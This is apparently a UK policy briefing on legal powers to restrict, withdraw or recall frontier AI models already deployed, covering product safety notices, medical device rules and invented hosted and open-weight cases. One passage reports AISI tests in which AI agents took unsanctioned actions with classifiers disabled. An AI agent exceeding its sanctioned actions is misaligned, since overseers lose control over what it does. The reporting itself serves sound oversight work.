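# Powers to restrict or withdraw frontier AI models already deployed in the UK

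## What withdrawing a deployed AI model means, and who in the UK can order it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and, increasingly, work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. Most companies that build these models are headquartered in the United States or China. People in the UK use the models through apps, through other firms' software, and by downloading them.

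Developers and governments test many frontier models before release, but tests miss things, and a dangerous ability may come to light only after many people have the model. A UK authority can order the supplier of a toaster with a wiring fault to stop selling it and to recall those already sold. No UK statute contains a power written for doing the same to a general-purpose AI model. Whether older powers stretch far enough, and whether Parliament should write a new one, depends a good deal on where the model is stored, who holds copies of it, and which company can turn it off.

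### How a frontier model reaches UK users

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy of them and strong enough computers can run it. The developer saves versions of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. A company may serve several checkpoints in turn under one product name, so a customer who uses "the same" model in March and in May may be using two different sets of weights.

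Most of the best-known frontier models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer also builds safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are refusals trained into the model itself. Others are account checks or classifiers. Classifiers are separate AI filters that inspect requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A developer can tighten or loosen a classifier overnight, which changes what users can get from a model without changing its weights.

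Several parties stand between a model's developer and its users. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes a chain that runs from developers, through platforms and hosting companies, to particular business uses. These parties differ a lot in what they could do to carry out an order to stop.

The developer has the most control. It can take a version of the model out of service, close accounts, or refuse requests from a whole country. A cloud company may only rent machines to the developer, but it may also sell access to the model under its own contracts. In that case, closing the developer's app does not by itself end the cloud company's service. A business that builds on the model, such as a UK bank, might run a customer assistant that sends every question to the hosted model through an API, the interface by which one company's software sends requests to another's. The bank can shut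 down its assistant or move it to a different model, but it cannot stop the original model for anyone else. The end user can only stop using it.

The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights on a download site such as Hugging Face, and anyone may then copy, alter and run them. The site can delete its page, but anyone who already has a copy can still host the model themselves, and the files do not include classifiers that ran on the developer's servers. Copies also spread fast. CFG's *Beyond the binary* found that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people go on to run a model, but the number of copies is what matters for a recall.

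### Restriction, suspension, withdrawal and recall

People use the terms restriction, suspension, withdrawal and recall loosely, which does little harm for most products. Restriction leaves a product on the market but limits who may use it or for what. Suspension temporarily stops supply while someone examines or corrects the risk. Withdrawal ends further supply but leaves copies already supplied where they are. Recall means getting back, or making harmless, a product already in users' hands. For AI models, the umbrella term for all such measures after release is "deployment correction".

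Withdrawing a toaster from sale is quick because shops only have to clear their shelves, but recalling it means tracing the owners, which is slow and never complete. The provider of a hosted AI model can do both at once by shutting off access. Recall is even harder for an open-weight model, because users hold their own copies.

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The developer blocks some accounts, countries or kinds of request | The download site limits who can get the files; people who already have them can ignore the limit |
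| Suspension | The service stops and can start again later | The site hides the files for a time; existing copies keep running |
| Withdrawal | The developer and every cloud reseller end the service | The developer and the site delete the files; existing copies, including those on other sites, keep running |
| Recall | Ending the service achieves this too, because users never held the weights | Every holder would have to delete its copy, and nobody has a list of holders |

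For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same act. Programs the model has already written still work, and a thief who copied the weights still has them, but the provider keeps far more control over the model than a manufacturer has over physical goods it has sold. For an open-weight model, withdrawal takes minutes but recall may be impossible. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard evidence to this effect in its 2026 inquiry into AI safety. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a summary of the inquiry's findings, records that some models "cannot reliably be recalled once widely copied and distributed".

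A UK order would most naturally restrict access to a model by country. Developers already treat the UK as a separate market. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Governments have also ordered this kind of restriction. In June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. Cutting off one group of customers is therefore technically feasible, but that directive came from the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters.

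### The UK position in December 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that knows most about these models. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes its primary role as testing new types of model for potentially harmful capabilities, before and after release. It does this by agreement with developers. *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (eWEEK, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI access to their recent core models before release.

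The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot order a developer to do anything, including withdraw a model. If its scientists found a serious danger in a model already released, they could tell the developer, tell ministers and publish their findings, but the developer would decide what to do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. After release, a power to give orders would matter mainly when the two assessments differ, because a developer that agreed with AISI about the danger would probably act without an order.

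Developers do have their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of leading AI companies' published policies, identifies limits on access and commitments to halt deployment under certain conditions. But each company decides for itself whether those conditions are met, and the thresholds vary between companies.

Otherwise, the UK relies on existing regulators, each of which acts on uses of AI in its own field. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency deals with software sold as a medical device, the communications regulator Ofcom with certain online services, and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data. If a diagnostic product built on a hosted model gave patients dangerous advice, the medicines regulator could act against the product, but the underlying model would remain available to everyone else.

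Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on the companies that develop the most powerful models. Rough records that the government had introduced no such law as of October 2026. It had obtained a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it. This power does not itself let ministers stop a model. They would have to write the regulations first, and a model that can break into computer networks is a different problem from one that produces illegal images.

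The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. The government tabled an AI amendment to it on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how much the amendment does. Smith, who is critical of it, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models, and apply sanctions if they refuse. She says a developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. Miller, the technology chief of a security firm, reads the amendment in the opinion piece *Cyber security* as a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost "oversight or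 control" of an AI agent. Miller adds that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

The difference matters for inspection and testing, but less for withdrawal, because neither writer describes a power to order a model off the market. The Bill had not become law by the start of December. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street press release of 1 December, still said that the government "will pass" it and table a further amendment.

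Other evidence from the autumn also suggests that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment. When the government announced a set of AI defences on 12 October, Narayan appealed to developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, responded in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans held "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She spoke a week before the amendment to the Bill appeared, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published a month after the amendment, still lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework.

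On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. In the exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he offered this as one of four principles to start an international conversation and announced no domestic power to go with it. Peers had already called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems by early September, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026).

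### Two examples

Two invented cases make the difficulty easier to see.

In the hosted example, a foreign developer runs a frontier model on servers abroad and sells access to it in the UK through an app and an API. British companies have built products on it. Three months after release, testers discover that the model can break into computer networks and move from machine to machine with little human help, which the tests before release had missed.

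The downloadable example has the same discovery and timing, but the developer released an open-weight model. By the time anyone knows about the attacks, people in many countries have copies. Some have altered their copies, and some run them on rented machines in British data centres.

The harm in both cases travels over the internet, whereas ordinary product recall assumes that a dangerous product does harm where it is located. If the hosted developer obeyed a UK order by cutting off its UK customers, an attacker in another country could still use the model against British hospitals, while British defenders would have lost access to it. Smith mentions that OpenAI's tools helped to find a flaw in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. A model that finds such flaws helps whichever side, attackers or defenders, finds them first. This suggests that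 a worldwide restriction on network-attack requests could protect the UK better than a complete withdrawal from the UK alone. A UK order could still be useful, since the attacker may be in the UK, and a developer might prefer to fix the model everywhere rather than lose the UK market.

An order would have to specify exactly what it applies to. A product name may cover several checkpoints, and an order against one checkpoint might miss a near-identical successor that the developer releases the next day. The danger may also come from combining a model with tools and access. eWEEK notes that any testing law would have to say whether it covers only the base model or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access, and an order to stop would have to be equally precise. In the downloadable example, the order would also have to deal with altered copies.

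To switch off the hosted example everywhere, a withdrawal order would have to bind the one company able to do so, which is abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes most leading developers as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. British businesses that resell the model or build on it are well within that reach, but they control only their own small part of the supply. For the downloadable example, an order could bind the developer, the download site, the data centres and every person with a copy.

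The evidence needed to justify withdrawing a model may depend on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. eWEEK reports that in July 2026 AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do. The developer of a hosted model could fairly reply that its customers never use the model under those conditions, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a classifier.

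## Recall and withdrawal notices for consumer products

*The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* provide the power to withdraw unsafe consumer products, such as a faulty toaster, from sale. They do not apply to risks covered by a more specific safety law, such as the one on toys. If any existing UK law lets an official order an AI model off the market for being dangerous in itself, rather than as part of a medical device or an online service, the Regulations are a likely candidate, because they are meant to cover products that have no safety law of their own.

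### The duty to supply only safe products

Regulation 5 sets out the general safety requirement, which bars producers from placing a product on the market, offering it or supplying it unless it is safe. A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk, or only the minimum risk compatible with its use and consistent with a high level of protection for people's health and safety. Any other product counts as dangerous. An authority can skip some of the usual steps when a risk is "serious", meaning that it requires rapid intervention, even if its effects are not immediate.

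The producer is normally the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is abroad, the producer is its UK representative or, if it has none, whoever in the UK places the product on the market. Anyone else in the supply chain whose work affects the product's safety also counts as a producer. Shops and wholesalers that only pass the product along are distributors.

Several of these duties continue after the sale, which matters for dangers that nobody knew about at release. Producers must stay informed about their products' risks and be ready to issue warnings, withdraw products or, as a last resort, recall them. Under regulation 9, a producer or distributor who knows that a product it supplied poses unacceptable risks to consumers must notify an enforcement authority "forthwith", in writing, and describe what it is doing about them. If the risk is serious, it must also identify the product or batch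 precisely and provide any information that would help trace it. Lunt and Samuel (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, point out that this duty applies even if no accident has happened. A supplier who did not know of the risk but ought to have known commits an offence by failing to notify.

Under regulation 6, an authority can act against a product that meets every relevant standard if evidence shows that it is dangerous. A producer that took all reasonable care has a defence if prosecuted for selling an unsafe product, but an authority can still stop the sales, because its power to do so depends on whether the product is dangerous, not on whether anyone was at fault. This power would suit cases where a developer tested a frontier model carefully but missed a danger.

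### The five safety notices

An enforcement authority can serve five kinds of notice. Local councils must enforce the Regulations in their areas, and the Secretary of State, any other minister in charge of a government department, and the department itself are also enforcement authorities. A notice can be served on anyone able to carry it out, since the Regulations describe the recipient only as "the person on whom it is served".

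| Notice | What the authority must have | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension (regulation 11) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Regulations | Stop supplying the product while the authority organises safety checks |
| Requirement to mark (regulation 12) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the product is dangerous in certain conditions | Put warnings on the product, meet set conditions before marketing it, or both |
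| Requirement to warn (regulation 13) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the product is dangerous for certain people | Warn those people directly, publish a warning, or put one on the product |
| Withdrawal (regulation 14) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the product is dangerous and, for a product already on sale, that the supplier's own action is not enough | Stop supplying the product, with no end date, and alert consumers if the notice requires it |
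| Recall (regulation 15) | Reasonable grounds to believe that the product is dangerous and that consumers already have it, plus the further conditions below | Use reasonable endeavours to get the product back from consumers |

Suspension has the lowest threshold, because the authority needs only to suspect a breach and does not have to believe that the product is dangerous. Suspension and withdrawal notices are also flexible, because each forbids supply "without the consent of the authority", and the authority can attach conditions to its consent. An authority could therefore ban a product and immediately allow it back on sale if a safety feature is added.

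Authorities must act in proportion to the risk. Unless the risk is serious, they must first encourage suppliers to fix the problem voluntarily. Whenever feasible, they must hear the recipient's views before serving a notice. The recipient then has 21 days to challenge the notice in a magistrates' court, or before a sheriff in Scotland. Ignoring a notice is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison, a fine of up to £20,000, or both. Directors who consented to the offence, or whose neglect caused it, are also guilty.

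The Secretary of State can also demand information, records and samples when deciding whether to serve a notice, and it is an offence to refuse without a reasonable excuse. AISI has no such power and relies on agreements with developers to obtain this material.

### Conditions for a recall notice

Recall has the most conditions. The authority must have reasonable grounds for believing that the product is dangerous and that consumers already have it. It can order a recall only if no other order under the Regulations would prevent the risk and the producer or distributor is not already taking satisfactory and sufficient action. The authority must also give at least ten days' warning. During that time the recipient can demand, at its own expense, an opinion from an independent adviser chosen by the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators on whether the product is dangerous and whether a recall would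 be proportionate. The authority must take account of the opinion but does not have to follow it.

If the authority considers that a serious risk needs urgent action, it can skip the ten days and need not show that voluntary action has failed. But it must show, even in an emergency, that no lesser measure would be enough. The recipient has seven days to ask a court to suspend the recall until the court decides the appeal. Regulation 17 does not give this option for the other four notices.

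A recall notice requires the recipient to use "reasonable endeavours" to organise the return of the product, so a recall that brings back only a few items is not in itself a breach. The notice can require the recipient to contact buyers where practicable, publish a warning, and arrange for collection or disposal. Consumers have no duty to respond. If the authority cannot find anyone to serve with a notice, or the recipient does nothing, the authority can carry out the recall itself, but it can only do what a notice could have required.

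### Whether an AI model is a "product"

Recall and withdrawal notices apply only to products. The definition in the Regulations covers products that are intended for consumers, or that consumers are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions, and that are supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not for money. It does not mention software or physical form. A company that gives away an open-weight model to promote its business would probably meet the commercial test, while a university group that posts one for other researchers might not.

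A hosted model raises a more basic problem because it closely resembles a service. The Regulations cover products that a business gives consumers for their own use as part of a service, such as a hotel room hairdryer, but exclude equipment that the provider uses to supply the service, particularly anything on which consumers ride or travel. A bus run by a bus company is therefore excluded, even though passengers depend on it.

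A hosted model resembles both the hairdryer and the bus. The user decides what to do with it, as a guest does with a hairdryer, and "supply" in the Regulations includes making a product available for consumers to use in the context of a service. But the developer operates the model and keeps control of the weights and servers, which makes it more like the bus. An authority could argue that the Regulations cover hosted models, but its emergency order would then rest on a doubtful definition, and the developer would have good reason to go to court. The app on the user's phone is easier to describe as a product, but stopping the app would leave the same model available through a web browser.

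An open-weight model avoids this problem because the user receives a file, but it has long been unclear in English law whether software supplied without a disc or device counts as goods. In *Computer Associates*, the Court of Appeal held that it did not (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). CIR Magazine's *Product liability* reports that the EU's Court of Justice later held that software can be goods even without a physical medium, at least under the directive on commercial agents. Neither ruling was about the 2005 Regulations, which use the word "product" rather than "goods", so a court could still decide either way.

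The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets people claim for injury or damage from defective products without proving fault. The Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems, however they reach the customer, and a definition of "supply" that includes downloads. These proposals suggest that the present law does not clearly cover them. The reform would help people who have already suffered harm to claim damages, but it would not let an authority order a model off the market. The Commission does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

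A model used by businesses can still fall under the Regulations if consumers are also likely to use it, even if the supplier did not intend it for them. A developer that sells the same model to companies through an API and to the public through an app is supplying consumers through the app. A model sold only to banks for fraud detection would fall outside the Regulations. A small open-weight model that runs on a home computer is likely to have consumers among its users, but the largest and most capable open-weight models need data-centre machines that few households own. The most dangerous open-weight models may therefore be the least likely to be covered.

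*The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), a Department for Business and Trade consultation that closed on 23 June, proposed ending this distinction for products generally. The basic safety rules would apply to products that businesses buy for their own use as well as to consumer products. This would settle the question about business use but leave the questions about software and services open.

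### The notices applied to the two examples

If a court accepted that the hosted model in the first example, which can break into computer networks, was a product, the authority would next have to show that it was dangerous. The definition of a safe product refers to the health and safety of "persons", so the people at risk need not be the model's own users. An attack that shut down a hospital would count because it could injure patients, but it would be hard to show that the theft of customer records from a bank threatened anyone's health or safety. The duty to notify under regulation 9 is narrower. It depends on risks "to the consumer", so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report because its own customers were safe.

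The developer would also argue that crime is not a normal use of its model, just as burglary is not a normal use of a crowbar. The authority could answer that such misuse is reasonably foreseeable. It could add that the model's risk is more than the minimum compatible with its use, because the model could write ordinary software just as well with network-attack requests blocked. The developer would reply by citing the Regulations, under which the feasibility of making a product safer is not a ground for treating it as dangerous. The authority would then have to show that the risk was unacceptable in itself, which it could probably do only with good test results or evidence of a real attack.

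If that succeeded, a suspension notice would suit the first weeks, while AISI or someone else checked the early findings, and a withdrawal notice would suit the period after. It would cut off existing subscribers as well as new ones, because each new session makes the model available to consumers again. Since the withdrawal notice would be enough, the authority would not need a recall notice and probably could not lawfully serve one.

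Since a full withdrawal would also cut off British defenders, the authority could instead ban supply without its consent, then consent on condition that a classifier blocks the dangerous requests. It might get a similar result from a requirement to mark, which can impose conditions on marketing the product. These provisions come closest to a targeted restriction on a hosted model, although their drafters presumably had physical products in mind.

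Updates are harder to handle because a notice must describe the product well enough to identify it. This is simple for a toaster with a model number, but an AI model's checkpoints keep changing, and a notice broad enough to cover the next one might also ban a version that the developer had already fixed. The authority can vary a notice after serving it, but cannot make it more restrictive, so it would have to serve a new notice if the developer released a new and equally dangerous checkpoint under a different name.

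The authority would also have trouble finding the right person to serve with a notice. If the foreign developer has a UK representative, the representative counts as the producer. If it sells online directly to UK customers and has no representative here, there may be no producer within reach, and the authority would have to turn to cloud resellers and British firms that build on the model. Regulators already have this problem with physical goods. In its consultation, the Department for Business and Trade complains about sellers, "often based overseas", who undercut responsible businesses by ignoring the safety rules. A £20,000 fine would not deter a frontier developer much, but the threat of prison for its directors might if they travelled to Britain.

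If the authority serves a withdrawal notice and the product turns out not to be dangerous, it must compensate anyone with an interest in the product for the resulting loss, unless that person's own neglect or default led to the notice. It has a similar liability if it suspends a product and there was no breach. A council can afford compensation for a household appliance such as a toaster, but the bill could be far larger for a model that thousands of companies use. A local trading standards team seems very unlikely to take that risk, so in practice the decision would fall to a minister.

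In the example of the downloadable model, a withdrawal notice could require the developer to stop offering the files. It could also require the download site to take them down, if the site counts as a distributor and someone can enforce the notice against it. But by then many people have copies, which is the situation recall is meant for.

Recall in the Regulations means getting the product returned, but someone who sends a copy of a model file back to the developer still has the original. The nearest equivalent is deletion. A recall notice can cover disposal as well as return, so an authority could require the developer to organise this. The developer would have used reasonable endeavours if it wrote to everyone who had registered to download the model, published a warning and explained how to delete the files. Anyone who wanted to keep the model could still do so without breaking the Regulations.

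A company that altered the model and released its own version might count as a producer, because its work affects the model's safety, and the authority could then serve it with a separate notice. A hobbyist who did the same would not count as a producer. The notices do not obviously reach a British data centre that only rents out machines either, because it does not supply the model. Courts can order dangerous products to be forfeited and destroyed, which works well for a container of toys at a port, but for an open-weight model this would mean finding each copy and normally giving its owner a chance to object.

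A requirement to warn covers only people who are at risk and have received the product, so it would not cover a hospital attacked with someone else's copy of the model.

### The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025

The minister Justin Madders (2025) told the House of Commons that the *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* lets the Secretary of State make regulations to reduce the risks that products present. The Act itself bans very little, but ministers could use it to make detailed rules that replace the 2005 Regulations entirely.

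Section 2 of the Product Regulation and Metrology Act lets ministers set requirements for a product's components, "whether tangible or intangible", and intangible components include software. Andrew Litchfield, in *Product Regulation and Metrology Act receives Royal Assent*, written for the law firm Gowling WLG, sees this as a major change and tells software developers that "the regulatory landscape just shifted". He is right about software inside a physical product, but the Act does not cover a model on its own because, as Jones Day notes in *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025), it defines a product as a tangible item.

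Ministers could, for example, make rules for a talking toy and the language model inside it, and could probably require the maker to stop selling the toy if the model gave children dangerous advice. If the toy sends each question over the internet to a hosted model, it is less clear that the model is a component of the toy. In either case, the rules would apply only to the toy. The Act also lets ministers impose duties on online marketplaces, but a site that offers only model files would probably not be covered because it lists no tangible products.

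The government has used the Act, though not for AI. The first regulations, which came into force in April 2026, updated noise limits for outdoor equipment. Kate Dearden (2026), in *Products*, a written answer to an MP, said machinery would be next. On 31 March, the government began consulting on a larger change, the replacement of the 2005 Regulations. Mayer Brown's *UK Government Launches Consultation to Overhaul Existing Product Safety Regime* (2026) calls this potentially the most significant overhaul of the regime in two decades and says it includes proposals on "AI-enabled products". Sheridan (2026), in *Tightening the net*, describes these proposals as very high-level.

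The department plans to keep the present definition of a safe product. The law firm CMS reports that the proposals would make cybersecurity part of assessing whether a product is safe, and that a parallel consultation proposes civil fines and modernised enforcement powers. The cybersecurity change most naturally concerns products that are easy to hack, so it may not cover a model that is itself secure but good at hacking other systems.

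The reform could narrow the law's coverage of AI models. An authority can currently argue that an open-weight model is a product under the 2005 Regulations, because their definition does not require a physical object. New regulations under the 2025 Act would have to concern tangible items and their components. If they replaced the 2005 Regulations without a provision for software, authorities would lose that argument. By contrast, the Law Commission is moving towards wider coverage in the law on compensation, so a person injured by an AI model might eventually be able to sue over it as a product even if no product safety authority could withdraw it.

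### Notices for internet-connected products

The product security rules in the more recent *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* have applied since 29 April 2024. They cover consumer devices that connect to the internet or to a network, such as smart speakers, cameras and televisions. Makers must meet basic security requirements. For example, they may not ship every device with the same easily guessed password. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the national product regulator, enforces the rules on the government's behalf, according to its guidance page *Regulations*.

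The office can serve three kinds of notice. A compliance notice requires a business to fix a failure within a set period. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the office may list the steps in the notice and ask for proof that the business has taken them. A stop notice orders someone to stop an activity that breaches a duty under the Act, and the office can serve one before a breach if it has reasonable grounds to believe one is likely. The recipient normally gets ten days' warning, but the Secretary of State can skip the warning in urgent cases, according to the official explanatory notes on enforcement, *Chapter 3*. The office can serve a recall notice on a manufacturer or its authorised representative, an importer or a distributor if there are reasonable grounds to believe that products already with customers fail to comply. According to OPSS's *Consumer connectable product security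 regulations*, the office can also impose fines, ask a court to order forfeiture, and publish details of failures.

The stop notice in particular would be useful against a hosted model because it targets an activity and does not require authorities to track down objects. But it can be used only for breaches of the Act's duties, which concern the security of connected devices. A developer would not breach any of those duties if its chatbot were found to be capable of breaking into hospital networks. Under the 2005 Regulations, by contrast, an authority can act on danger alone.

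The Act could reach a smart speaker with a built-in model if the speaker failed the security requirements. OPSS could then stop its sale or order a recall, but the model would remain in other products. A model running on a remote server is not a consumer device, and neither is a file of weights. The computers people would use to run a downloaded model are also mostly exempt. Compliance & Risks' *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (2022) and Regulations (2023)* lists desktop computers, laptops and tablets without a mobile connection among the exceptions, unless they are designed exclusively for children under 14.

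## Stopping medical devices and dangerous work: MHRA and HSE powers

Product safety law doesn't settle whether a hosted AI model is a product. Two other British regulators work under laws that partly avoid this question. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, which are legally defined to expressly include software. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, can stop a dangerous activity without deciding what kind of object is causing the danger. Both regulators can act without going to court first.

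### When software counts as a medical device

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, a medical device is any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, preventing or treating disease in people. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising determine this intended purpose, regardless of the technology inside the product.

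According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims for it. A model is probably a medical device if someone develops or adapts it for medicine, or if its developer claims it has a medical use.

The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives nine worked examples of tools that listen to a medical consultation and turn it into notes or letters, often using a general-purpose language model. A tool that only summarises the conversation for the doctor to check is not a medical device, but an identical tool is one if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. A tool whose maker states that it offers no clinical advice is still a device if the maker also promotes an "insights" feature that suggests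 diagnoses, because a disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim made elsewhere. An agent that reads the transcript and orders follow-up tests by itself is also a device.

Intended purpose also determines the device's risk class, and therefore how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. Software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for making one, generally falls into class IIa or above, which means an approved body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) must certify it. Class I, the lowest class, gets much less scrutiny. Experts advising the MHRA pointed out that nobody verifies a class I manufacturer's statement of intended purpose when the device enters the market. A manufacturer still gains little by being vague, because the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* treats a badly defined purpose as a potentially serious failure to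 meet the device rules.

This test suits frontier models less well than products that do what their makers designed them to do, because a capability that nobody intended does not change the intended purpose. The MHRA says that misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently create a new purpose, although it expects manufacturers to keep a product's behaviour in line with its stated purpose and to consider what a reasonable user would expect of it. A general chatbot probably does not become a medical device just because many people ask it about their symptoms.

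The MHRA has some evidence of how far a product's behaviour can drift from its purpose. In its AI Airlock programme, it works with manufacturers to test the device rules on real products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products, including TORTUS, a note-writing tool for doctors. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) records possible out-of-scope output in about 39% of real-world notes when the tool ran without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. These figures come from one company's case study. It is also unclear which safeguard produced the improvement, since a guardrail against manipulation had no significant effect in real use, where users were not trying to manipulate the model. Even so, a rate of one note in five suggests that manufacturers will find it hard to keep a language model to its declared purpose.

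### Compliance, suspension and safety notices

The *Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021* allows an "enforcement authority", in practice usually the MHRA, to issue three kinds of notice to deal with a non-compliant or unsafe device.

The authority can issue a compliance notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone who markets or supplies a device is breaking a particular provision of the device rules. It can require that person to comply, to prove it, and to take any other steps it specifies. It must allow at least 28 days for each of these, so a compliance notice is little use in an emergency.

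A suspension notice is much quicker. The authority need only consider that restricting a device's availability "may be necessary" to protect health or safety. It need not suspect a breach, whereas it must for a suspension notice under the consumer product rules, and the Act does not require it to hear from the supplier first. The notice bans supply without the authority's consent for up to six months, a period the authority can shorten but not extend.

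A safety notice has no time limit and can impose whatever prohibitions or requirements the authority considers necessary to restrict the device's availability to protect health or safety. The authority can ban supply, make the recipient publish warnings at its own expense, or require it to organise a recall so far as reasonably practicable. As with consumer products, recall is a last resort. The authority must give the recipient a reasonable opportunity to respond before serving the notice, unless the need is urgent.

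Before choosing a notice, the authority can demand information or records, but here too it must allow at least 28 days. It might therefore have to suspend a device before receiving the manufacturer's test results, which would fit the low threshold for suspension.

Anyone affected by one of the three notices has 28 days to ask a court to change it or set it aside. This presumably includes a hospital that relies on a suspended device as well as its manufacturer. The court can set aside a suspension or safety notice only if satisfied that the notice is not necessary to protect health or safety, which favours the authority. Those affected can apply for compensation only if the court changes the notice or sets it aside, but the amount could be large if the authority suspended a widely used AI device.

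Breaching a notice is a crime, punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both. A defendant has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence to comply. Company officers can also be guilty, as under the consumer product rules.

### What the manufacturer must do without an order

Device law also requires manufacturers to look for problems and correct them without waiting for a notice. Their duties became stricter in Great Britain on 16 June 2025, when *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* came into force. According to the MHRA's guidance page *Introduction and scope*, the new duties apply to devices placed on the market or put into service from that date, and Northern Ireland follows EU rules instead.

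The manufacturer must run a surveillance system throughout the device's expected working life. It must collect complaints and users' experiences, follow what happens to similar devices abroad, and set thresholds at which it will reassess the risk. If it identifies a risk that compromises safety or performance, it must act as soon as possible. A dangerous behaviour that testers discovered months after release would trigger this duty, even if nobody had been hurt.

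The manufacturer must also report serious incidents to the Secretary of State, meaning those that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Indirect harm counts, such as when a wrong result from a diagnostic device leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

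Under the Regulations, a field safety corrective action is a step a manufacturer takes to make devices already in use safer. It can be a recall or withdrawal, but for hosted software it might be a server change that reaches every user at once. The manufacturer normally assesses the risk of the planned action, sends the Secretary of State a report and a draft of the notice to users, then carries out the action and monitors it. In urgent cases it can act first and report afterwards. At the end it must provide evidence that the action worked. An AI developer might find this harder than the maker of a faulty pump would, because a model that passes a test after a correction may still fail when a request is worded differently.

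If a manufacturer takes corrective action abroad on a model of device that it also supplies in Great Britain, but does not do the same here, it must tell the Secretary of State and explain why. A similar duty on frontier developers would be particularly useful for AI models controlled from abroad, because it would alert a UK authority when a company had restricted a model elsewhere but left it available to British users.

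Surveillance depends on someone noticing a problem, and the MHRA doubts that this works as well for AI as for older devices. Its Airlock report says the rules assume that changes in performance are discrete and detectable, but some AI systems may change continuously in ways that are hard to observe. Manufacturers lack clear guidance on what to monitor, how often, and which changes matter. The manufacturer of Eye2Gene, a tool for detecting genetic eye disease, may have no reliable answer to check the tool against, because few patients have these conditions and even genetic testing is often inconclusive.

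Good performance can also make errors harder to catch. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use. Participants in an MHRA workshop noted that doctors may check a tool's work less carefully once it has proved reliable, so its remaining mistakes are more likely to get through. This is a concern rather than a measured effect, but it applies to any power that relies on users to report faults.

### Software that keeps changing

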